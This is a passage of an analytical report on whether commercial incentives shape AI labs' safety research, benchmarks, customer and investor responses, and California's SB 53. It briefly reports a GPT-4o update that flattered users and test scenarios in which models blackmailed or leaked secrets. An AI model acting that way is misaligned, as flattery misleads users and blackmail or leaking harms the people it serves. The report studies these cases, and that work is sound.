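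The prediction about safety by design has held up best. In 2025, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind proposed a system that protects an AI agent from hostile instructions by design, but it surrounds an ordinary model and doesn't replace it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents and goals are, fell from 17.6% of safety papers across the research field in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Delaney and colleagues count agent foundations as part of safety by design. Since the decline covers the whole field, the labs' need for profit can't be the only cause.

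They also expected labs to do somewhat more work on controlling untrusted AIs if outsiders showed it was promising. OpenAI's automatic monitoring of Astra is a practical example of control, and was one of the measures that let OpenAI keep working on a model it then sold.

### Harm after release

Delaney and colleagues left out research on what models do once people are using them, but Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) included it in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three labs plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. Using keywords and then a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight topics by title and abstract. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

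The companies' safety papers increasingly covered alignment and testing, mostly before release, while universities had come to do most of the research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to high-risk uses and harms. They found 67 matching papers from the companies, about 4% of the companies' total, and 217 from the universities, about 6% of theirs.

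Each rate below is a group's count for a topic divided by its total number of generative AI papers, which is 1,527 for the companies and 3,578 for the universities.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Companies, per 1,000 | Universities, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
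| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Companies studied false statements, which annoy their own customers, about twice as often as universities did, and misinformation, which mostly harms other people, about a third as often. We would expect these differences if commercial benefit mattered. But companies studied persuasion and flattery at nearly the same rate as universities, even though such research could embarrass them or lead to less engaging products.

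The commercial explanation also doesn't easily account for the low figure for universities. They don't sell chatbots, yet only 6% of their papers touched on these subjects. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data, since the companies keep the records of how people use their models. No paper on behaviour from either group covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. *Brainrot* (2026) finds that academic research on AI safety still concentrates on information hazards, discrimination and hate speech, although the number of safety papers grew from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025.

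Keyword searches are a crude way to measure neglect. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones were safety research, so the 4% probably overstates how much safety research companies did on these subjects. But the searches would also have missed a study of lonely users that never used a word like "addictive".

Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies avoid this research partly because the findings could be used against them in court. Staff at other technology companies have described the same fear. A lab that studies a hypothetical future model faces less legal risk of this kind than one that documents harm to its current users.

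### Safety scores that rise with capability

Counting papers also assumes that research labelled as safety makes models safer than they would otherwise have been. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this for the benchmarks that researchers use to measure progress. They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. From these they calculated the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component:

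capability score of model i = (B · PC1)ᵢ

B is the table of standardised scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and PC1 is the set of weights. The resulting capability score captured about 71% of the variation among the models. The researchers then correlated the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed.

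| Safety benchmark | A high score means the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
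| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks written by people | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful or power-seeking choices in games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the top four benchmarks are about as closely tied to capability as an ordinary capability test is. Around half of the safety benchmarks were like this. A lab can improve its score on them by training a bigger model, which it wanted to do anyway, and then announce the result as progress on safety. The paper calls this safetywashing and attributes it partly to public relations. One example it gives is the BBQ test for bias, which includes easier questions that its creators added only for comparison. Scores on those questions have a correlation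 of 0.77 with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result.

The choice of formula can have the same effect. Researchers often use the Brier score to judge whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The score adds the gap between the two to a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, but the correlation fell to 0.20 when Ren, Basart and colleagues measured only the gap.

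TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.70 with capability even among base models, which have not had the training that turns them into chatbots. So the correlations probably don't exist only because the labs with the most capable models also do the most safety training. A high correlation means that the improvement would probably have come without a safety team. The improvement is still worth having, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for everyone.

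The benchmarks at the bottom of the table matter more for external harm, because making models more capable isn't enough to improve results on them. Flattery is an example. Anthropic's research, which Strauss and colleagues describe, found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Training on human feedback, the most profitable safety technique, can therefore make models more prone to flattery.

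### Later benchmarks

Ren, Basart and colleagues asked the creators of new safety benchmarks to report how closely the benchmarks' scores track capability, and several have done so. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, separates honesty from accuracy by testing whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. On *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer over many steps, more capable models were generally safer.

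These correlations can depend heavily on which models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Accuracy on the harmless records correlated at 0.85 with general knowledge among the first nine models, but at only 0.16 among 20. *Safetywashing* used 26 chat models, most of them now obsolete, so its exact figures may not hold for current models.

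Wang, Han and colleagues also found that R-Judge's main score could mislead a buyer, because a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets, models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44). A lab could make the same model look safer or more dangerous than its rivals by choosing its benchmarks carefully.

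### Other explanations

Employees' values, as well as commercial benefit, could explain this mix of research. Many people at these labs joined because they worry about AI, and they may study what interests them. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left employees' values out of their analysis, although all three labs were founded partly to reduce large-scale risk. Strauss and colleagues attribute the focus on alignment partly to a belief in catastrophic risk, which they criticise as an ideology. If they are right, that belief helps explain why labs publish on power-seeking and hidden objectives, which bring little commercial benefit.

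Researchers also choose problems they can make progress on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit with no product to sell, was once a leading advocate of agent foundations but moved away from the subject because it doubted that the work would produce significant results in time. *Whose Safety?* finds that work on attacks, defences and limits on what models can do grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Labs had commercial reasons to want this research, but university researchers also took it up once they had chatbots to attack. Ease of study and commercial benefit are hard to separate here because the models that are easiest to study are the ones that companies sell.

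Secrecy makes paper counts understate some kinds of safety work and overstate others. A lab may withhold a technique because it would help competitors, which could be one reason why honest AI has so few papers. It may also withhold defences that attackers could learn to defeat, and Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although companies use filters on their products every day. Interpretability research is relatively safe to publish, so it probably makes up a larger share of the papers than of the work.

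Publishing rules have apparently become stricter. Google DeepMind published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, possibly to keep findings from competitors. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold their training code and dataset sizes. The blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) relays complaints from Google DeepMind safety researchers that resources and permission to publish were hard to get.

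The same blogger used a language model to sort the titles of the labs' publications up to 2025 and found that the share about safety was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams started to publish more, not because it was doing less safety research.

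## Do customers and investors reward safety, and what do labs do when it costs them?

The business case for AI safety depends on customers who will pay for it, or at least leave a company that neglects it. A business that buys an AI model has good reason to care about reliability, because wrong answers embarrass it. It also has good reason to care about privacy and security, because leaks and break-ins expose its secrets. It has much less reason to care whether a stranger could use the same model to build a weapon. No independent survey of business buyers seems to have separated protection for the buyer from protection for other people.

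Existing surveys and market commentary mostly concern worries more ordinary than severe harm to outsiders. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI and found that "the value didn't arrive". Futurum Group's analyst note *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* describes intense scrutiny of reliability and security in the market for AI platforms. Buyers may still care about severe harm to outsiders, but a survey about the value of an investment will naturally turn up complaints about value instead.

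### Customers who objected to safety monitoring

Customers' actions in 2026 are better evidence than their survey answers. In June, Anthropic released its flagship model, Claude Fable 5, and began keeping users' prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days. According to 华尔街见闻's *反噬来了，英伟达限制使用 Anthropic 模型*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, Anthropic was worried that people would use Fable for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that it couldn't catch a sophisticated attacker by looking at one conversation at a time. An attacker might use one account to learn how a piece of software works, a second to look for flaws and a third to write the attack. Each request could pass for ordinary work, so Anthropic can see the pattern only if it keeps the records and compares them across accounts.

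The policy overrode zero data retention contracts, in which Anthropic had promised some companies that it would keep none of their data. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reports that large customers reduced their use of Anthropic's models or demanded new guarantees. *AI数据隐私担忧升温*, 李's Chinese summary of that reporting, gives the details.

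| Customer | What it stopped | What it used instead, or kept |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Offering Fable to its own clients | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with zero data retention |
| Nvidia | Using Fable for sensitive work such as monitoring its supply chain | Its own Nemotron models, with Fable for less sensitive tasks |
| Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy | Using Fable on proprietary cybersecurity software | Not reported |
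| A large American utility | Plans to test Fable on core power infrastructure | Anthropic's products in finance and human resources |

These customers wanted privacy because they feared that AI companies could learn from their intellectual property. They penalised Anthropic for a control that mainly benefits the possible victims of an attack. In the invented budget of five controls, privacy and protection for outsiders competed for the same money. With this control, they conflicted directly, since Anthropic could not both delete the records and search them.

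Anthropic kept the policy but softened it in September, letting eligible companies apply to store the records on their own servers while reserving the right to withdraw the option. The cost of the policy is hard to isolate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the filing, lists data retention among several reasons for a disappointing third quarter, along with unpopular models and strong competition from Astra. Revenue still grew 45% in those three months.

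The records also benefit Anthropic because they can help it catch competitors who copy its models by collecting the models' answers (known as distillation). But a company thinking only of sales would probably have exempted customers whose contracts already promised zero retention.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic had to submit its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before selling shares to the public. In it, the company tells investors that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract businesses and that losing this reputation would hurt sales. It also warns that delaying or limiting its models could slow it down relative to its rivals.

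Neither warning is strong evidence about customers, because companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, and Anthropic's list runs to about 90 pages. "Positioning" also refers to how customers see the company. Few of them can check whether Anthropic protects its model weights well, so it could keep its reputation after the work behind it stopped.

According to the filing, models that Anthropic had released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts total revenue for the quarter at $17 billion, so the newest models earned at least $13.6 billion, or about $148 million a day. A delay would cost much less than that, because most customers would keep paying for older models while they waited. But even if it cost only a tenth as much, two more weeks of testing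 a new model would cost about $200 million, and six weeks about $620 million. Few tests could recover that cost unless they prevented a failure that customers would notice.

Customers can also leave quickly. In *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, Fried (2026) notes that many pay by usage and have made no commitment for future years. If a rival releases a better model during the delay, they can switch to it with their next request.

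Fried also reports that between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, which Anthropic would lose at first if it removed every rule-breaker. Some outside experts think much of this revenue came from distillation, which Anthropic has commercial reasons to stop, so the figure doesn't show that the company tolerates dangerous customers for their money.

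Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company in the filing by playing down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic chose its reasons to suit its audience, as Sonenshein's MBA students did when they wrote to a boss. That would be evidence of what the company thinks investors want, which could differ from what they actually want.

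### How investors responded

Investors did not seem put off by what Anthropic disclosed before it went public. *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model, so that it could better protect its weights from theft. The company had also warned that its directors' public-benefit duties might conflict with shareholders' financial interests. It still raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and the shares opened 34% above the offer price.

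The buyers may have wanted the growth and put up with the safety measures. They couldn't buy shares in an otherwise identical company that took less care, so we can't infer from the price how much they valued the measures. Shareholders who dislike a delay can sell, but they will struggle to vote it down because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board.

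A more direct test came on 30 November, when chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

Economists study such reactions by estimating an "abnormal return":

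AR = R − (α + β·M)

R is the share's return that day and M is the market's. α and β describe how the share usually moves. Researchers estimate them from months of earlier prices, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days. Other news could also have moved the price. Over the weekend, there were rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, which some investors may have taken as a sign of how capable its models were. Amodei also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors. And the company may have already disclosed the same delay in its prospectus, in which case investors were reacting to something else. One morning's trading can show at most that a six-week delay did not frighten investors.

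Some investors may treat safety as ordinary risk management. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes an AI agent's failure as an operational risk that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and a loss of business customers' trust. This gives shareholders a reason to want good controls on products. They have less reason to want protection against the worst disasters, because they can lose only what they paid for their shares and most of the cost would fall on other people. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, cites Anthropic's warning that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

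### Was the delay good business?

Along with the November delay, Anthropic reassigned staff to safety work. It had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) reports that the company also postponed some product launches. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

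Part of this has a business explanation, because the more Anthropic's models are worth, the more it should spend to protect them from theft. Anthropic was also facing public criticism. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with it.

The sceptical view of such announcements is that slowing down is profitable. Albergotti (2026) argued this in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* after Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down. The argument has some force for an industry-wide slowdown, because a lab that earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old has to keep paying for new ones, and if every lab slowed down, each could earn money from its current models for longer. A lab that slows down alone doesn't get this benefit,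 because its customers can switch to competitors.

That makes the six-week delay harder to explain as a way to increase sales. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause because such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as its chief science officer said in a remark quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. In November, the company still chose to delay for six weeks, though it was no longer willing to promise such a pause.

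More than two months earlier, competition had pushed Anthropic toward a release. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cites three people who said in September that the company was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum, soon after Amodei's call for a slowdown. The report suggests that the company's leaders were weighing both pressures at once, though considering a release doesn't mean they rushed one.

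### Refusing a military customer

The clearest case of a lab putting a restriction ahead of a sale is Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because those purposes could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk.

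Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and by late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

The refusal put all of Anthropic's federal business at risk, and possibly some of its other business. The company warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a broader warning that Anthropic's stance on safety could attract "disproportionate regulatory action". Some customers may have come to Anthropic because they admired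 the refusal, but we can't distinguish them in its quarterly revenue from customers who just wanted a better model. Revenue kept growing after February, so the dispute did not cripple the company, though revenue might have grown faster without it.

A safety test takes money and staff time, while a ban on certain uses requires almost no spending but can lose a lab the customers who wanted those uses. In Anthropic's case, that customer was the federal government, and the people the ban would protect from surveillance weren't paying Anthropic for it. Based on customer revenue alone, a compromise would have made more business sense. One could argue that an elected government, rather than its supplier, should decide which lawful uses are acceptable, but that is an objection to the restriction itself and doesn't affect whether it was profitable.

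### Was the Mythos warning an advertisement?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it publicly. According to *AI, at a Crossroads*, the company considered the model too dangerous because it had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic let selected organisations use it to secure their own software. In June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

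The restriction therefore cost Anthropic about two months of general sales of its best kind of model, but it also brought the company a lot of publicity. Some observers thought the announcement was overhyped, and other warnings have met the same suspicion. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a letter in which the British politician Darren Jones mentioned claims that talk of human extinction was "marketing hype" ahead of AI companies' stock market listings.

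The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less clear how much Mythos had improved in practice at finding flaws, the ability that had made the news. On this evidence, Anthropic had good reason to be careful.

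A true warning can still be good marketing. Announcing that a model is too good at a difficult task to be sold is one of the best ways to convince businesses that it is the best at that task, so we can't infer from the publicity why Anthropic held the model back. We can learn slightly more from the form of the restriction. Giving defenders a head start protects everyone who uses the software they fix, including people who will never pay Anthropic, but it also introduced the model to large organisations that could become customers. A business case could explain a short, well-publicised restriction like this one, but not one that lasted for years.

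Later Mythos models seem to compare less favorably. City AM, citing the Financial Times, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Few customers would have noticed whether the institute had access.

### Choices at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI faced a similar conflict over Astra, which it released four weeks after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. The extra safeguards do not seem to have weakened OpenAI's competitive position, since Astra did well enough to put Anthropic under pressure to respond. Much of the spending on them also had a commercial motive, because a second incident like the break-in at Hugging Face would have alarmed customers. A company guided by the business case would release the model after four weeks, as OpenAI did, provided the safeguards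 worked.

OpenAI also made a different choice from Anthropic on data retention for at least one customer. It gave Palantir access to Astra with zero data retention, which won business that Anthropic's policy had put at risk but meant OpenAI could not search Palantir's records later for signs of misuse. OpenAI could have had safety reasons to think this acceptable, since it may screen requests as they arrive and Palantir is a known company rather than an anonymous account. But the sale alone would be enough to explain the decision.

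Microsoft was offering even more privacy. It had begun to court OpenAI's business customers, and according to 李 it pitched at least one of them a system that would run entirely on private servers, for millions of dollars over several years. A supplier that never sees a customer's requests generally can't compare them with anyone else's, so selling this kind of privacy makes it hard to monitor across accounts. Microsoft was also planning stricter limits on what its models would do in areas such as cybersecurity and dangerous substances. These limits are built into the model and don't require the company to read its customers' data, so Microsoft can adopt them and still sell privacy.

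An earlier case at OpenAI concerned harm to its own users. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote a week later that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off. But users in trials had liked the new version, and the company went ahead. It started withdrawing the update within days, after widespread complaints. OpenAI gave up little by withdrawing it, because the previous version was available and popular.

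Commercial reasoning can explain both the release and the withdrawal. Users' approval is a good measure of whether a product will sell, and OpenAI gave it more weight than the testers' unease. Once the flattery became an embarrassment, OpenAI had a commercial reason to remove it. If the model had flattered people more subtly, they might have kept liking it, and the company would have had no such reason.

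### Rewards from employees

Amodei's theory of how competition improves safety relies more on recruits than on customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says the goal is to make safety something on which AI companies compete, though he concedes that commercial incentives can also drive a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He adds that something similar "sometimes" happens with customers or the media.

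This is one chief executive's account of his own strategy, and he has an incentive to believe it works. But it could explain some choices that customers' demands cannot. Unlike a hospital buying a chatbot, employees can see whether a company protects its model weights or cuts its testing short. If researchers who are hard to replace care about these controls, a lab has a commercial reason to fund the controls even when no customer asks for them. The refusal to the military and the six-week delay both make more commercial sense if the alternative was losing staff. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and some of those sacrifices may have helped it hire.

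However, staff have not stopped the AI race. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in 2026, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported his comments but stayed at the company. Samuel Marks, another of Anthropic's safety leads, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason AI companies kept developing a technology they believed could cause human extinction.

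## When does a safety claim made for marketing become an obligation?

A company that advertises its safety gives its critics, its staff and sometimes a prosecutor a statement to compare with its conduct. Scholars disagree about how much difference this makes. Some think the claim takes the place of action. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to keep up appearances and avoid inspection, and King and Lenox thought Responsible Care helped poor performers hide among better ones. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) describes an AI version called "trustwashing", such as when a company publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. If the pledge alone wins the customer, the company has no commercial reason to do more.

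The opposing view is that public claims bind the speaker over time. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) argues that a gap between what a company says about its social responsibility and what it does isn't necessarily bad, because the gap can stimulate improvement. An executive interviewed by the researcher Lisa Koep called public statements a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing's summary of her study. Koep's interviewees worked in corporate social responsibility, so they had some interest in believing that announcements matter.

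The theory's supporters later became more cautious. In *Talk-action Dynamics*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2019) borrowed from the philosopher John Austin, who pointed out that some statements are also acts. Someone who says "I promise" has made a promise, whether or not they keep it. But what happens next depends on who hears the promise and whether they do anything about it. Keeping the promise may also cost more than the company expected, or conflict with its other goals. Both theories could therefore be right about different companies, depending on who is listening and what those people can do.

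### Banks and the Equator Principles

*Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) examines the Equator Principles, voluntary rules for banks that lend to large projects such as dams, mines and power plants. Campaigners had attacked four big banks for financing activities such as logging and palm oil. Those four and six others launched the principles in June 2003, and by September 2011 there were 70 members. Bankers at first justified joining mainly with a business argument, the risk to their reputations and loans. A project lender gets its money back almost entirely from the finished project's earnings, so a protest that stops the project can wipe out the loan.

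Joining was easy, and one campaigner said a press release was enough. Interviewees also described ways around the rules, such as inventing a milder risk category or relabelling a project loan as ordinary corporate finance. One banker had met people from a member bank who were surprised to hear that it needed to train its project finance staff about the environment.

The researchers conducted 42 interviews and coded more than 750 public documents from 2003 to 2010. In the early years, banks wrote mostly about how many others had joined. From about 2007 they wrote more about training, reporting and internal procedures, which campaigners had already been demanding. Some interviewees called the principles a Trojan horse because they had brought sustainability specialists into the banks. These specialists pushed for more than their employers had intended, sometimes with help from outside campaigners.

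That is roughly what the second theory predicts, but the documents only record what banks wrote, so the new commitment could have been just more convincing talk. Haack and colleagues say they can't tell whether criticism caused the change. The Trojan horse story appeared only twice in the documents and came almost entirely from interviews, some with people who look good in it. One campaign group complained that nobody knew whether any environmental or social outcome had improved.

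In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik described a policy that changed decisions as well as language. He studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had officially adopted a numbers-based way of setting budgets, while its managers went on setting them informally. To run the official system, the agency hired people who were trained in the new methods and believed in them. As these people gained numbers and influence, the agency began to use the system. This is only one agency, but it suggests how a symbolic policy can become real, since the people who are good at writing the required reports may also care whether they are true.

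AI labs hire such people too. A safety framework needs staff to run the tests and draft the risk reports, and those staff will notice if managers ignore the results. But they have influence only while they stay. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a study of an award-winning cosmetics company, found that high public ambitions raised employees' moral expectations, so they could come to see the company as hypocritical when it fell short. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a theoretical paper, predicts that staff will disengage if managers keep repeating an ambition that the company's practice contradicts. If the employees who take a promise most seriously leave first, the company loses the people most likely to press it to keep that promise.

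### Promises under inspection

Polluting factories provide better evidence about when companies keep such promises, because regulators have decades of records on them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations.

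Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to keep them. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of a company's wish to do right but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

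An earlier paper by the same researchers, described in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), found that facilities that committed to police themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, on average. The evidence for this was strong among facilities with clean records, but there was no evidence for it among those with worse records. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of facilities that had made the commitment. This sensibly frees inspectors to visit other plants, but it removes one of the conditions under which facilities kept their promises.

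The facilities chose to commit, so some might have improved anyway. Inspecting a factory is also easier than judging whether a lab has tested a model well. Still, the findings are a reason to ask separately how severely the new AI laws punish a broken promise and how likely anyone is to discover one.

### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law's main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that learned to build equally capable models with less computing could keep some of those models outside the law.

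The law requires each large developer to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the framework must explain how the company assesses its models for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, handles cybersecurity, and governs these decisions internally. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. Google DeepMind and xAI loosened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without giving outsiders a clear reason. A lab covered by the law could no longer do that without publishing a justification.

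The bill text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These are the harms a manager ranking controls by profit would be most likely to neglect, as in the invented budget of five controls. The law requires the company to say publicly what dangerous-capability testing it does, though it doesn't make that testing profitable.

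Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that large developers must include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires them to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment for models they use only internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that these summaries are confidential, so a lab's customers can't compare them with its public claims, though the state can.

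SB 53 treats false statements and broken promises separately. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* describes a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models, how the company manages that risk, and whether it complies with its own framework. A false statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) points out that a company can also be penalised for departing from its framework, even if it never lied about it. A large AI lab in California can now break the law by decoupling its practice from its stated policy, which Meyer and Rowan regarded as a normal way to run an organisation.

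A violation may still be hard to prove. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as violating a framework remains legally unclear. A lab that promises a test before every release breaks that promise if it skips one, but it can hardly violate a provision that lets its leaders accept whatever risk remains.

In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for a model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and said it had complied. Before SB 53, the dispute would have been about whether OpenAI had kept voluntary commitments it had published. There seems to be no public record of a fine under the law so far.

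The largest fine is $1 million per violation, down from the $10 million the bill originally allowed, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million in less than eight minutes on average. If two more weeks of testing would cost the company about $200 million in sales, the attorney general would have to prove 200 violations for the fines to match what the company saved by skipping the tests. Most of the deterrent would have to come from embarrassment and lawsuits by other people.

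The provisions on employees may do more. Staff responsible for assessing critical safety risks are protected from retaliation if they report violations, and the company must remind them of their rights every year. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), a whistleblower who uses the company's internal channel is entitled to monthly updates on the investigation. California has no inspectors in the labs, so the specialists a company hires because of its safety framework are best placed to notice when the company isn't following it. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, which matters if a lab uses them for testing.

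### Two documents at Anthropic

In December 2025 Anthropic published a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says on its website that the new document is meant to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. The older policy remains voluntary and describes what the company considers best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". OpenAI also keeps a document on legal compliance separate from its main framework.

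The two Anthropic documents only partly overlap. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for which the voluntary policy has no capability thresholds. The voluntary policy has a threshold for automated AI research, which isn't among the risks Anthropic lists for the compliance framework.

Anthropic's conditional promises to delay a highly capable model are in its voluntary policy, so if the company broke one, the attorney general couldn't simply cite the compliance framework. The ban on misleading statements might still apply, since it covers anything a lab says about managing catastrophic risk, wherever the statement appears. But a sincere statement of intention doesn't become false if the company later changes its mind.

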